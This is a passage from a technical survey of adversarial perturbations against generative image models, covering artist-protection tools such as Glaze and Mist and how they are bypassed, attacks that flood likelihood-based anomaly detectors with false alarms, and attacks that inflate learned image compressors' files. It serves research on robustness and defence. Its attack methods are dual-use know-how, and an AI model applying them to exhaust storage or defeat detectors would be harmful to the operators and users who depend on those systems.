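| DeepFloyd IF, stage II | pixels | 85 | 87 | 82 | 86 |

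The models differ in training data and resolution as well as in whether they use an encoder, but the split is too consistent to be a coincidence. Lee and colleagues provide evidence from an intervention. They retrained only the encoder of Stable Diffusion to withstand perturbations, without changing the decoder or the diffusion model, and report that the system then resisted several kinds of protective perturbation.

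The denoiser may still influence where the attack pushes the code. Liang and colleagues observed that attacking the encoder alone added noise to the background of generated images but left most of the content intact, while AdvDM also changed shapes and colours. This is compatible with the encoder account if the encoder makes large changes possible and the denoiser's error helps determine which of them occur.

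The table doesn't show that pixel-space models have robust likelihoods. Editing a picture begins by adding a lot of noise, which hides the perturbation, but the likelihood also depends on how well the network handles very low noise levels. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, a perturbation limit of 8/255 allows a change of about 0.06. That is about six times the standard deviation of the noise when it is 0.01, but only about a sixteenth when it is 1. A perturbation could therefore lower the likelihood considerably without affecting an edit, and only measuring the likelihood directly could rule this out.

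### Mist and attacks with a target

AdvDM's authors soon combined the two kinds of attack. Liang and Wu (2023), in *Mist*, choose the perturbation δ that maximises

w · E‖η − η̂(z_t, t)‖² − ‖E(y) − E(x + δ)‖

In the first term, η̂ is the denoiser's prediction of the noise η, and the outer E is an average over noise draws. This term, called the semantic term, is AdvDM's loss. In the second, textural term, E is the encoder and y is a target picture, so the attack moves the protected picture's code towards the target's. The weight w balances the two terms. High-contrast targets worked best, and the default target is a dense pattern of the word "MIST".

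Liang and Wu tested Mist on paintings by Van Gogh with 100 steps and a budget of 17/255, twice that of AdvDM. They compared textual inversion, which leaves the model's weights unchanged, with DreamBooth, which retrains the denoiser on the pictures. The table gives the precision of the generated images, so lower values mean better protection:

| Loss | Textual inversion | Same, after routine preprocessing | DreamBooth | Same, after routine preprocessing |
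|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Semantic only | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.96 |
| Textural only | 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Combined (default weight) | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.72 |

The semantic loss works best when the denoiser isn't changed after the attack. Under DreamBooth it is the weakest of the three losses, and after preprocessing it offers no protection. The textural loss protects better under DreamBooth, presumably because DreamBooth leaves the encoder unchanged. The combination avoids the worst failures of either loss but is rarely the best choice. The figures are rough, because every precision is a multiple of 0.02 (one image in 50) and the results don't vary smoothly with w.

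Zheng and colleagues' method, ACE, steers the denoiser's output towards the same chaotic pattern for every protected picture, rather than aiming to lower the likelihood. They protected photographs of faces with a perturbation budget of 4/255, fine-tuned a model on them and ran a face detector on the model's output. The detector failed to find a face in any image after ACE, but failed on only 4% of images after AdvDM and 33% after Anti-DreamBooth, a rival tool. It also failed on only 7% after a variant of ACE with an added encoder term, although that variant's images scored worse on general quality. In a survey of 1,304 artists, ACE produced the worse image in 55% of comparisons with Anti-DreamBooth, a much smaller advantage than in the face-detection test.

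The proposed explanation for ACE is that its perturbation creates a systematic error in the denoiser's output during fine-tuning. The model learns an opposite bias to cancel this error, and the bias then appears in every image it generates. The measured error and the learned bias pointed in partly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.30 (−1 would mean exactly opposite). This adds to the encoder explanation, because the encoder can enlarge the initial error that the model adapts to during fine-tuning.

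Rhodes, Bhagat and colleagues (2023) show in *My Art My Choice* that a picture can be protected without using a likelihood. They train a network to produce the protected picture, with an objective that rewards bad output from the diffusion model and keeps the protected picture close to the original.

### How well the protection lasts

Developers initially reported that their perturbations were durable. Glaze, the best-known tool, shifts a picture's latent code towards another style. *Glaze* (2023) reports a success rate above 85% against a variety of countermeasures, but later tests have been much less favourable.

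In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) evaluated Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth on five historical and five contemporary artists. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 protected pictures per artist and asked crowdworkers to compare the results with imitations made from unprotected art. Simple methods that require little expertise bypassed all three tools. Even without these methods, Glaze's protection weakened considerably because the researchers used a different standard program for fine-tuning.

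The crowdworkers were not artists, who might notice flaws in an imitation that crowdworkers miss. Hönig and colleagues approached artists, but most were reluctant to take part in a study that might discredit the tools. Hönig and colleagues argue that lay people are potential buyers, so an imitation that convinces them can still hurt an artist's sales.

Xue and Chen reached a similar conclusion with automated scores. In their tests, protection with AdvDM raised the FID of edited pictures from 166 to 297, and countering the protection lowered the score to 161.

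Glaze's team criticised an earlier method of bypassing their tool because it was evaluated with automated scores and performed poorly on contemporary artists. Hönig and colleagues designed their user study with these objections in mind. They also tested updates of Glaze and Mist that appeared after the main study and found them no more effective than the originals. After they disclosed their results, Glaze's team released version 2.1, which Hönig and colleagues acknowledge protects against the specific attacks in their paper.

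Zheng and colleagues, whose code became the second version of Mist, concede that one simple countermeasure works well against ACE, but they argue that the most powerful countermeasure they tried removes so much detail that the imitation fails anyway. That result may depend on the quality of the countermeasure, since Hönig and colleagues found that Mist's original evaluation used an outdated countermeasure and that a newer version of it did significantly better.

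A new release of a protection tool also can't help pictures already in circulation. The artist has to choose the perturbation before publishing, while an imitator who has downloaded the picture can wait for better tools or a different model. Hönig and colleagues consider this disadvantage inherent in the approach. *My Art My Choice* avoids this problem by assuming that the imitator is unaware of the protection, an assumption that becomes less realistic as protection tools spread.

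Work on both defeating and strengthening protective perturbations continued in 2025. The robust encoder of Lee and colleagues suggests that model developers could make many existing perturbations ineffective by replacing one component, even if they only wanted better image quality. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* seeks perturbations that survive removal attempts. Independent tests from 2026 are hard to find, so the 2024 user study remains the strongest evidence on how well such protection works against a determined imitator.

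## Effects on anomaly detectors and image compressors

An attack on a likelihood score causes harm when a system relies on that score. A small perturbation can make an anomaly detector reject a normal input or an image compressor produce a much larger file.

### Detectors that flag improbable inputs

A likelihood-based detector flags an input x if log p(x) falls below a threshold τ. The developer usually sets τ with a held-out sample of normal inputs, for instance at the value that 99% of them exceed. The detector then falsely flags about 1% of normal inputs, and the developer hopes that abnormal ones fall below τ.

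A detector that scores inputs in bits per dimension flags everything above a cut-off. Suppose the cut-off for a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 is 4.5. A photograph that scores 3.4, the average for clean test images, passes. The one-level attack by Pope and colleagues raised the average to 6.3, and the detector would flag a photograph with that score even though it looks the same as before. Raising the cut-off to 7 would let the photograph pass again, but it would also admit more abnormal inputs. It would still be too low for a two-level attack, which raised Glow's average to 14.

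If the detector blocks the inputs it flags, the attack can cause it to reject valid ones, so that a scan is sent back to the hospital or a customer cannot pay. If the detector only raises an alert, someone has to investigate it. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, a detector that checks 10,000 normal inputs a day produces about 100 false alarms. An attacker who perturbs 500 of those inputs raises the number to about 600. Operators may then loosen the threshold or stop reading the alerts, and either makes it easier for a real anomaly to get through.

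The attacker needs a way to alter inputs that would otherwise count as normal. People who submit their own data rarely gain from having it flagged, unless they want to flood the operators with false alarms. A more plausible attacker is someone who can change other people's data before it reaches the detector, or who publishes images that others will later submit. The attacks on likelihood scores described so far were all experiments, which don't show how often anyone attacks a detector in use.

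*FlowGuard*, a recent system, uses a lower-tail threshold. It was tested on CIFAR-10 photographs instead of network traffic, with 200 legitimate queries and 200 synthetic ones from each of two methods for copying a model. The filter blocked 96.5% of the queries from one method and all of those from the other, but it also blocked 17% of the legitimate queries. The test set was half malicious. If only one query in 100 were malicious and the error rates stayed the same, about one blocked query in 18 would be a real attack. Operators would have reason to distrust such a filter even without an attack on its likelihood score.

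The evaluation also gives a rough idea of how much an attacker would have to lower a legitimate photograph's likelihood to get it blocked. In a demonstration with ten queries and a threshold of 5,000, the five legitimate photographs had log-likelihoods between about 8,500 and 16,900. If these figures are in nats, the attacker would have to lower the log-likelihood of the least probable photograph by 1.6 bits per dimension, and that of the most probable one by 5.6. A one-level attack lowered Glow's average by 2.9, but *FlowGuard* doesn't test its own flow this way. It mentions attackers who optimise against the density model, but only ones who want to make malicious queries look more probable.

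### Outliers that score as normal

A lower-tail threshold can also accept outliers without any attack. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don’t Know?* reports that a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 assigned higher likelihood to photographs of street numbers than to CIFAR-10 test images, with averages of 2.39 and 3.46 bits per dimension. A cut-off of 4.5 would accept nearly all of these outliers. Similarly, a Glow trained on clothing thumbnails gave handwritten digits 1.83 and clothing 2.96. PixelCNN and a VAE showed the same pattern. However, a Glow trained on street numbers correctly gave CIFAR-10 photographs the lower likelihood.

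When Choi and colleagues used the likelihood from a Glow model to separate images of street numbers from CIFAR-10 images, the AUROC was 7.5, far below the 50 expected from random guessing. Reversing the ranking would have worked much better, but a developer who doesn't know what the anomalies will look like can't know when to reverse it.

A better model would not necessarily solve this. Kim and Yoon start from a formula by Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem. Let P be the distribution of normal inputs, Q the distribution of outliers, and p the model. The average log-likelihood of normal inputs minus that of outliers is

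KL(Q ‖ p) − KL(P ‖ p) + H(Q) − H(P)

H is the entropy, which measures how much the data vary. Even with a perfect model, for which KL(P ‖ p) is zero, the outliers score higher on average if their entropy is lower than the normal data's by more than KL(Q ‖ p). Images of street numbers have plainer backgrounds than CIFAR-10 photographs and vary less, so a model trained on the photographs can fit them well and still assign higher likelihoods to the street numbers.

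A deterministic attack turns each photograph into exactly one attacked image. With whole-number pixel levels, the distribution Q of attacked images then can't have more entropy than the originals, so the drop in average likelihood has to come from a larger KL(Q ‖ p), where p is the model's distribution. There is therefore no particular reason to expect a correction for low-entropy outliers to help against attacks.

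### Would other detection scores resist the attack?

Several scores combine the likelihood with other information to catch natural outliers. Researchers have mostly tested these scores on ordinary datasets. Choi and colleagues also tested attacked inputs, but they perturbed them to raise a VAE's likelihood. An attack that causes false alarms lowers the likelihood instead, so the effect of such an attack on these scores has to be inferred from their formulas.

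Samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian lie far from its mean, even though the density is highest there. An input with an unusually high likelihood can therefore be as abnormal as one with an unusually low likelihood, so typicality tests flag both. This catches many street numbers, but because the test still flags low likelihoods, it would flag the photograph attacked to 6.3 bits per dimension, just as the simple threshold does. An attacker can also cause a false alarm by raising a normal image's likelihood until it is too high.

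Another version of the test measures how far an input's latent code lies from the sphere where typical codes should lie. For Glow on CIFAR-10, this sphere has a radius of √3072, or about 55. Choi and colleagues found that the mean radii for CIFAR-10, street numbers and faces all fell between 42 and 54, so even the normal images were off the sphere. An attack that enlarges the latent values would push the code far outside the sphere, and the test would flag it.

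The Watanabe-Akaike information criterion (WAIC) uses several models trained separately. Choi and colleagues trained five and computed

WAIC(x) = mean of log p(x) − variance of log p(x)

where the mean and variance are taken over the five models. Separately trained models tend to disagree about inputs unlike their training data, and the variance term lowers the score of such inputs. With Glow, WAIC raised the AUROC on street numbers from 7.5 to 100. The variance probably deserves the credit, because *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* reports that averaging the likelihoods of five Glows changed almost nothing. Choi and colleagues were surprised by their own result. In a test with Gaussians, WAIC was highest at the origin, as the likelihood is, so they had expected it to fail on street numbers too.

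WAIC's variance term helps with natural outliers, but it would make a likelihood-lowering attack more damaging. Suppose five Glows assign a photograph the same log-likelihood, and an attack adds 2.9 bits per dimension to the score of one model and leaves the others unchanged. That model's log-likelihood falls by about 6,200 nats, which lowers the mean by about 1,200. But the variance rises by about six million, and WAIC falls by about that much. An attacker therefore needs the weights of only one of the five models. The median of the five log-likelihoods would not change, but using it would lose the variance term's advantage on natural outliers.

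WAIC also does not always improve on a single model. Choi and colleagues tried to detect fraudulent card payments with VAEs trained only on normal ones. The AUROC was 94.6 for one model and 94.7 for the ensemble. At a true-positive rate of 95%, the false-positive rates were 15.7% and 15.2%. A classifier trained with examples of fraud had a false-positive rate of only 4%.

Likelihood regret, a score for VAEs, measures how much the ELBO rises when the distribution over codes is optimized for a single input, starting from the encoder's output. It should be small for normal inputs, which the encoder has learned to handle well, and large for outliers. An attack that misdirects the encoder creates an error that this optimization corrects, so it raises the regret. In the earlier one-pixel example, the attack lowered the ELBO by 88 nats and left the log-likelihood almost unchanged, so the regret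 would rise from 0 to 88. An attack that lowered the likelihood without widening the inference gap would leave the regret unchanged. The optimized ELBO resists attacks on the encoder better than the regret does, provided the search finds a suitable code.

Complexity corrections subtract the size of the losslessly compressed image, in bits, from its NLL. A plain image has a low NLL but also a small file, so it no longer benefits from being simple. An attack that adds a fine pattern raises the NLL but also enlarges the file, so the subtraction cancels part of the increase. An ideal compressor can encode a one-level attack in at most 1.6 extra bits per value, so at least 1.3 of the 2.9 bits per dimension that the attack added to Glow's score would remain. A practical format such as PNG might need more extra bits for the pattern and so cancel more, but no sensible file would be large enough to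 offset Glow's average of 320 at a budget of 4.

A likelihood ratio compares an input's likelihood under two models, usually one of the normal data and one of either images in general or the background of the normal images. If a perturbation lowers both likelihoods by the same factor, the ratio doesn't change, so a perturbation computed on the first model alone might have little effect. An attacker who has both models can instead follow the gradient of the difference between their log-likelihoods.

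Kim and Yoon compared these approaches, apart from WAIC and likelihood regret, on ten pairs of datasets, using a Residual Flow to compute the likelihood. The table gives the AUROC for five of the pairs:

| Score | CIFAR-10 vs street numbers | CIFAR-10 vs faces | Street numbers vs CIFAR-10 | Faces vs CIFAR-10 | Digits vs clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 2.6 | 63.5 | 99.7 | 58.2 | 97.9 |
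| Complexity correction | 79.4 | 62.5 | 99.1 | 57.4 | 34.1 |
| Typicality of the latent code | 93.4 | 37.8 | 99.0 | 59.7 | 0.6 |
| Typicality of the likelihood | 88.7 | 36.3 | 99.4 | 60.8 | 96.9 |
| Likelihood ratio | 85.1 | 70.2 | 96.4 | 18.3 | 8.7 |

The first dataset in each pair is the normal one. Every alternative does much better than the likelihood on street numbers, but each does worse than guessing on at least one other pair.

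Kim and Yoon's own method adds random noise to each image before computing its likelihood. Images get more noise, and so a lower likelihood, when their features are less similar to those of stored normal images. A network pretrained on a large image collection computes these features. The method's AUROC was above 92 on all ten pairs. A variant that discards the image and scores only the noise did about as well.

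An attack on the flow would not work against this variant, because the flow never receives the image. Attackers would target the feature network instead. If a perturbation made a normal photograph's features look unfamiliar, the system itself would add the noise that lowers the score. Perturbations have misled networks of this kind since the first adversarial examples, so the method probably moves the weakness from the flow to the feature network.

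### How a lower probability makes a longer file

A learned image compressor passes a picture through an encoder network and rounds the resulting latent code to whole numbers. An entropy coder then stores these numbers, using short bit strings for probable values and long ones for improbable values. To display the picture, a program recovers the numbers and passes them through a decoder network. If ŷ is the rounded code and p the compressor's probability model, a good entropy coder needs almost exactly

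−log₂ p(ŷ)

bits. A value with a probability of one half takes 1 bit, and a value with a probability of one in 1,000 takes about 10. An attack that makes the whole code a thousand times less probable therefore adds about 10 bits to the file.

Learned image compressors are closely related to VAEs. Their training minimises the expected file length plus a constant times the reconstruction error, and a higher constant gives better pictures but longer files. During training, uniform random noise between −½ and ½ replaces the rounding of the latent values. The density of this noise is 1, so its logarithm is zero, and the KL term of the ELBO reduces to the expected file length. An attack on file size therefore targets the KL term, which has no upper limit.

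Whether a drop in likelihood is an error is more debatable for an anomaly detector than for an image compressor. When the likelihood drops, the compressor has to write more bits, whether or not its probability model is right.

*MALICE* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an attacker who wants to fill a device's storage or use up its bandwidth until the service fails. The attacker changes only the compressor's input images. The actual file length has no useful gradient because of the rounding and the coder, so the attack raises the estimated length, −log₂ p(ŷ), instead. It uses PGD, with up to 600 steps of about one pixel level each.

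The perturbation can have a Euclidean length of at most 30, with pixel values scaled between 0 and 1. Spread evenly over the 1.18 million values of a test image, a perturbation of that length changes each value by about 7 levels out of 255, though individual values may change more.

### Results for six compressors

Liu and colleagues attacked six existing architectures, each pretrained at six quality levels, on the 24 photographs of the Kodak collection. The architectures differ mainly in how they predict the latent values. The simplest, "factor", uses a fixed distribution for each value. The others store a small amount of side information, called a hyperprior, from which a network predicts distributions suited to the particular picture. Context models also use the latent values already decoded. The table shows how many times larger the average file became:

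| Model | How it predicts latent values | Lowest quality | Highest quality | Largest at any quality | Largest without access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| factor | fixed distributions | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.55 |
| hyper0 | hyperprior predicts the spread | 4.5 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 1.90 |
| hyperPri | hyperprior predicts mean and spread | 4.7 | 21.0 | 32.7 | 1.93 |
| hyperCm | hyperprior and context | 56.3 | 17.1 | 56.3 | 1.95 |
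| residOrg | as hyperCm, with a deeper encoder and decoder | 6.0 | 19.8 | 30.1 | 1.81 |
| residAtn | as residOrg, with attention modules | 2.8 | 8.6 | 8.6 | 1.80 |

The factor of 56 comes from hyperCm at its lowest quality, and it is high partly because the clean files are so small. They used 0.11 bits per pixel, or about 5.5 kilobytes per photograph, and the attack raised this to about 306 kilobytes. At the highest quality, files grew only 17-fold, but the attacked files were more than twice as large as those at the lowest quality, at 15.1 bits per pixel. The largest attacked files on average came from hyperPri at its second-highest quality. They used 21.7 bits per pixel, compared with 24 for an uncompressed colour image, so compression saved less than a tenth of the space.

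Random noise with the same perturbation budget increased file sizes far less. It made hyperCm's files 1% larger at the lowest quality, and the largest increase for any model was 38%. Nearly all of the extreme growth therefore comes from using the gradient to choose the perturbation.

Most attacked pictures still decompressed well. Liu and colleagues measured quality by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels, which falls as the squared error between the original and the reconstruction grows. PSNR dropped by 17% or less in 35 of the 36 models. In the other, residOrg at the highest quality, it fell from 36.7 to 20.9 decibels and the damage was visible. The attack had no term to keep the reconstruction accurate, but adding one would make sense for an attacker who wants to go unnoticed.

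### Why better predictions cost more

A compressor saves space by predicting latent values confidently, but it needs many bits to encode a value when a confident prediction is wrong. Suppose the model predicts a value with a normal distribution. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the coder needs about half a bit for a value equal to the predicted mean and about 40 bits for a value 4 away from it. If the standard deviation is 5, it needs 3.7 and 4.1 bits, respectively. A fixed distribution is usually wide because it has to cover every picture. A hyperprior can narrow the distribution for each picture, but the attacker can then corrupt the prediction as well as the value.

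Liu and colleagues suggest instead that simpler models guide the attack less well because their entropy estimates are less accurate. This is hard to accept, because a model's coder uses the same probabilities as its entropy estimate. Even if a simple model describes photographs badly, the estimate still predicts the length of the model's compressed files well.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Learning-based Image Compression Against Rate-Distortion Attacks*, tested the role of the hyperprior. They attacked a picture, then replaced one part of the compressor's computation with its value for the clean picture. In a context model of the same design as hyperCm, the attacked picture used 13.7 bits per pixel. Restoring the clean hyperprior features lowered this to 0.84, while restoring the clean latent values but keeping the attacked predictions lowered it only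 to 13.5. The attacked predictions therefore caused most of the increase in bits.

Overconfidence is only part of the mechanism. In the same model, the average predicted spread was about 20 under attack and 0.35 with the clean hyperprior. When the spread is 20, even a correctly predicted value takes between 5 and 6 bits to encode. The attack made the predictions both wrong and far too wide. The hyperprior did not have the largest effect in every design. In an early model that predicts only the spread, restoring the clean latent values helped slightly more than restoring the hyperprior.

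Wu and colleagues tested eight compressors, including newer transformer-based designs, and varied how much each attack targeted file size versus reconstruction error. Averaged over these attacks, files from a simple factorised model grew by only 0.3 bits per pixel, while those from a 2022 transformer model grew by 12.5. However, the factorised model had the largest average increase in reconstruction error and the transformer model the smallest, so the factorised model's resistance to file growth doesn't make it robust in general. These averages aren't directly comparable with the results in *MALICE* because the attacks differ in budget and aim.

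### Attacks with less knowledge

Liu and colleagues also attacked the compressors without access to their weights. They built a substitute network that imitates JPEG and trained five versions of it at different quality settings. They then perturbed images to enlarge the substitutes' files and ran the real compressors on those images. The best substitute enlarged hyperCm's files by a factor of at most 1.95. At the lowest quality, the factor was 1.4, compared with 56 for the white-box attack.

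These figures are for the most successful of the five substitutes for each compressor, so an attacker would have to query the target or guess which substitute to use. The perturbations worked best when the substitute's quality setting roughly matched the target's. Liu and colleagues expect that substitutes more similar to the target would do better, but they avoided them because training a modern compressor can take weeks. The figures are therefore a weak guide to what an attacker without access to the target could do with time to train a closer substitute. The perturbations also made JPEG files up to 1.53 times larger.

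The assumption of white-box access is easier to justify for compressors than for most detectors. Wu and colleagues point out that compression methods are usually standardised, because a picture compressed on one device has to open on another. An attacker could obtain the model by installing the software.

The attacker may still not know which quality level the user will choose. For this case, Wu and colleagues designed a single perturbation that targets six quality levels at once, with more emphasis on the levels where it is working poorly. For the context model, average file growth fell from 8.5 bits per pixel with a separate attack for each level to 1.2 with the shared attack. It fell much less, from 7.6 to 5.2, for a compressor that saves space by using a single set of weights at all quality levels, because sharing weights also lets one perturbation work at many levels.

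### Making compressors more robust

Liu and colleagues noticed that residAtn, which has attention modules, resisted the attack better than residOrg, which lacks them. These modules let a network weight some features more than others. The researchers added them to the factor model to make factorAtn. Under the white-box attack, factorAtn's files grew by a factor of 1.8 to 2.6, slightly more than the plain factor model's at every quality level. This is partly because its clean files are smaller, by 16% at the lowest quality and 7% at the highest. Its attacked files were also slightly smaller at every level. The attention modules thus mainly improve ordinary compression, and the robustness comes from the factorised probability model.

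The drawback of factorAtn is lower image quality. At the highest setting, factorAtn and hyperCm compress clean images to almost the same size, about 0.9 bits per pixel, but factorAtn's PSNR is 35.1 decibels against 37.0 for hyperCm, or 56% more squared error. Users would lose this quality on every image, including the great majority that nobody has attacked.

Wu and colleagues tested a defence called online updating, which leaves the model unchanged. Before compression, it adjusts the picture's pixels by gradient descent to reduce the same combination of file length and reconstruction error that training minimises. This partly reverses the attack, much as PixelDefend tries to do for classifiers. When they kept the context model's attacked predictions but restored the clean latent values, the file used 13.5 bits per pixel without a defence and 0.47 after online updating. Retraining on attacked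 pictures reduced the file to 2.65 bits per pixel and made ordinary compression somewhat worse.

Online updating adds many passes through the network for every picture. It also worked poorly on the two compressors that use one set of weights for all quality levels, because their gradients were unstable. In one of them, it lowered the same measurement only from 3.16 to 3.14 bits per pixel. An attacker who knows about the update could also search for pictures that still need many bits after it, just as an attacker can include a Markov chain when attacking a VAE.

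A simpler safeguard is to compress each picture with two programs and keep the shorter file, with one extra bit to record the choice. If one of the programs is a factorised model or JPEG, an attack that ruins the richer model's predictions can no longer produce a huge file. Clean pictures would keep nearly all the benefit of the richer model, but encoding would take longer. An attacker could still target both programs at once, but could enlarge the stored file only as far as the more robust program allows.

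## Adversarial training of generative models

When Wu and colleagues retrained compressors on attacked pictures, they were using adversarial training, a standard way to make a network more robust. For a likelihood model with weights θ, the developer tries to

minimise over θ the average over x of max { −log p_θ(x + δ) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }

The maximum inside the braces is the out-of-distribution attack. For each training batch, the program runs PGD against the current weights, then takes an ordinary training step on the attacked inputs. Each PGD step needs its own forward and backward pass, so a ten-step attack makes training take about eleven times as long.

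An ordinary model puts its probability where the training inputs are. Adversarial training pushes those inputs outwards before the model fits them, so the model spreads its probability over a wider region and gives less to the original data. Pope and colleagues calculated this trade-off for a Gaussian with the same variance σ² in all n directions.

### One round on a spherical Gaussian

The best attack on this model moves every input straight away from the mean. An input at distance r from the mean ends up at distance r + ε, and the attacked data are still spherical. Maximum likelihood sets the new variance to the average squared distance divided by n:

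E(r + ε)² / n = σ² + (2ε E[r] + ε²) / n = (1 + α)σ²

so α = (2ε E[r] + ε²) / nσ². The wider Gaussian has a lower peak and falls off more slowly. On clean data, the average log-likelihood drops by

(n/2) [log(1 + α) − α/(1 + α)]

while the average damage from an attack shrinks from nα/2 to nα/2(1 + α).

In ten dimensions with unit variance, the average distance from the mean is about 3.08, so a budget of 1 gives α ≈ 0.72. Retraining lowers the average log-likelihood of clean data by 0.61 nats and reduces the average drop caused by an attack from 3.58 nats to 2.09. Together, these changes make the average log-likelihood of attacked inputs only 0.88 nats higher than before retraining. The average over all inputs therefore improves only if attackers alter more than about 41% of them.

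### Does the variance keep growing?

Pope and colleagues state that the factor compounds, giving a variance of (1 + α)ᵐσ² after m rounds of training. In the example, ten rounds would multiply the variance by about 220.

This does not happen if every round starts from the clean data with the same budget. The best attack on a spherical Gaussian points away from the mean whatever the variance is, so the second round produces the same attacked inputs as the first, and the fitted variance stays at 1.72. The Gaussian fitted in the first round is already the best one for this threat, since no other Gaussian fits those attacked inputs better.

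Attacking the perturbed inputs again increases the variance, but not by a constant factor. A second push of length 1 gives a variance of 2.63, whereas the theorem gives 2.95. The theorem's result requires each round to draw new data from the latest fitted model and use a budget that grows with that model's standard deviation. The formula for α allows a growing budget because it measures ε in standard deviations, though Pope and colleagues do not say so. The budget would be 1 in the first round, 1.31 in the second and more than 11 in the tenth. A developer who wants protection against a fixed, barely visible change has no reason to train this way.

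A result from statistics supports the single increase. Nguyen, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2018), in *Distributionally Robust Inverse Covariance Estimation*, look for the Gaussian with the best worst-case likelihood when an adversary may replace the data's distribution with any Gaussian within Wasserstein distance ρ. This distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The problem has exactly one solution, which for a spherical Gaussian has standard deviation σ + ρ/√n. With the numbers above, its variance is 1.73, almost the same as after one round of adversarial training. The two differ slightly because ρ limits the root-mean-square movement over the whole distribution, while ε limits the movement of each input.

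### Narrow directions gain the most

The spherical case, in which the benefits of adversarial training seem too small to justify its drawbacks, leaves out the low-variance directions that make likelihoods sensitive to small perturbations. The solution by Nguyen and colleagues also covers unequal variances. It increases the variance in every direction, by the largest factor where the variance is smallest.

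In the earlier example, two input values have standard deviations of 1 and 0.01, and the attack budget is 0.1. Adversarial training raises the model's wide standard deviation by about 1% and its narrow one elevenfold, to 0.109. The attack that lowered the log-likelihood by 60 nats before training now lowers it by about half a nat. The log-likelihood of clean data falls by 1.9 nats on average, nearly all of it along the narrow axis.

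Photographs have many narrow directions, along which they vary little, so retraining should help far more on them than the spherical analysis suggests. Retraining also lowers the likelihood of clean photographs, by an amount that depends on how many directions are narrower than the perturbation budget.

### Why retraining fails against a universal perturbation

Pope and colleagues note that adversarial training does not help this model against a universal perturbation. Adding the same vector δ to every input shifts the mean of the data by δ and leaves the covariance unchanged. The retrained Gaussian is therefore just as narrow as the old one, but it is no longer centred on the clean inputs.

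In the two-value example, retraining only on shifted inputs makes clean inputs score 50 nats worse than before. If an attacker then reverses the sign of the vector, the inputs lie 0.2, or 20 standard deviations, from the new mean, and the average loss is 200 nats.

The failure depends on shifting every training input the same way. If the developer shifts only half of them, the two halves lie 0.1 apart, and a Gaussian fitted to both has a standard deviation of about 0.05 along the narrow axis instead of 0.01. Shifting every input but choosing the sign of δ at random for each would raise the standard deviation to about 0.1. Mixing clean and attacked inputs thus helps here because it widens the fitted Gaussian, not because it preserves clean likelihood.

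### Retrained Glow

Pope and colleagues tested two forms of adversarial training on Glow. One used only attacked images, and the other, which they call hybrid training, used equal numbers of clean and attacked images. The table gives the average scores on CIFAR-10 in bits per dimension:

| Training | Clean images | Attacked, budget 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.4 | 2.0 million |
| Attacked images only | 4.7 | 5.8 |
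| Hybrid | 3.6 | 5.9 |

Both retrained models keep attacked images below the uniform model's score of 8, so the collapse no longer occurs. The size of the improvement over normal training means little, because Glow's scores were unstable at this budget.

Under attack, hybrid training scores 0.1 bits per dimension worse than adversarial training, but on clean images it scores 1.1 better. Its clean score is still 0.2 worse than that of normal training, or about 600 bits per image. The gap is larger on LSUN Bedrooms, where the clean score is 2.9 with hybrid training and 2.4 with normal training.

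This loss on clean images is avoidable, at least in principle. A developer could keep both the normal Glow and the one trained only on attacked images, and average the two probabilities they give each image. The average is at least half the larger probability, so the combined score is at most one bit per image worse than that of the better model. One bit is negligible over 3,072 dimensions, though in a ten-dimensional Gaussian it is more than retraining loses on clean data. On these figures, the combined score would be 3.4 on clean images and no more than about 5.8 under attack, both better than the hybrid's. This would take twice the computation, and the estimate assumes that the attack on the retrained model came close to the worst case.

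It is uncertain whether 5.8 and 5.9 are close to the worst case. The test attack took 32 PGD steps, and the attack on RealNVP was still making progress after 50. Retraining against PGD can also make a model's gradients a poor guide to its weaknesses, as with PixelDefend. More steps, random starting points and a gradient-free search would be sensible checks. The CIFAR-10 results also stop at a budget of 8, and robustness at that budget does not imply robustness at 16.

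### What a detector gains

Even if the scores are right, a detector may still raise false alarms. The attack moves the hybrid's average score from 3.6 to 5.9, and a cut-off of 4.5 would flag a photograph that scores 5.9. A model's usefulness for detection depends on how far apart normal, attacked and abnormal inputs score relative to the spread within each group, which can't be determined from average scores alone.

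In the spherical Gaussian, retraining doesn't change which inputs a detector flags. The likelihood depends only on the distance from the mean, so a threshold that flags 1% of normal inputs corresponds to the same distance before and after retraining. The attack lowers the log-likelihood by fewer nats after retraining, but the threshold also shifts, so in the ten-dimensional example an attack with a budget of 1 still raises the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 15%.

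With unequal variances, retraining changes which inputs the detector flags. In the two-value example, the attack along the narrow axis almost always triggers a false alarm before retraining. With the wider fit and a threshold reset to flag 1% of normal inputs, it does so only about 2% of the time. But an abnormal input that lies 0.1 from the mean along the same axis, which the original model would have caught, now also passes about 98% of the time. The attacked input and the abnormal one can be identical, so no score could accept one and flag the other. Retraining is an improvement only if the operator doesn't need to detect changes that small.

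That condition may be reasonable for photographs when the abnormal inputs are different objects, but it is less reasonable for a hairline crack in a machine part. Pope and colleagues' hybrid training perturbs only normal images, to lower their likelihood, so it gives no direct protection against an attacker who raises the likelihood of abnormal ones. Whether a flatter Glow makes this attack easier remains to be measured.

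Results for other kinds of model are mixed. *ARAE*, a 2020 paper by Salehi, Arya and colleagues, found that adversarial training can improve detection. They used autoencoders, which have an encoder and a decoder but no likelihood, and flagged inputs with a high reconstruction error. Their attack perturbs a normal image to move its latent code as far as possible, and training teaches the network to keep the code in place and reconstruct the clean image. On brain scans, the AUROC for detecting tumours was 97.0, compared with 95.6 and 91.7 for two earlier methods. For haemorrhages in head scans, it was 84.8, compared with 81.6 and 51.2. These methods differ in more than their training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the attacks.

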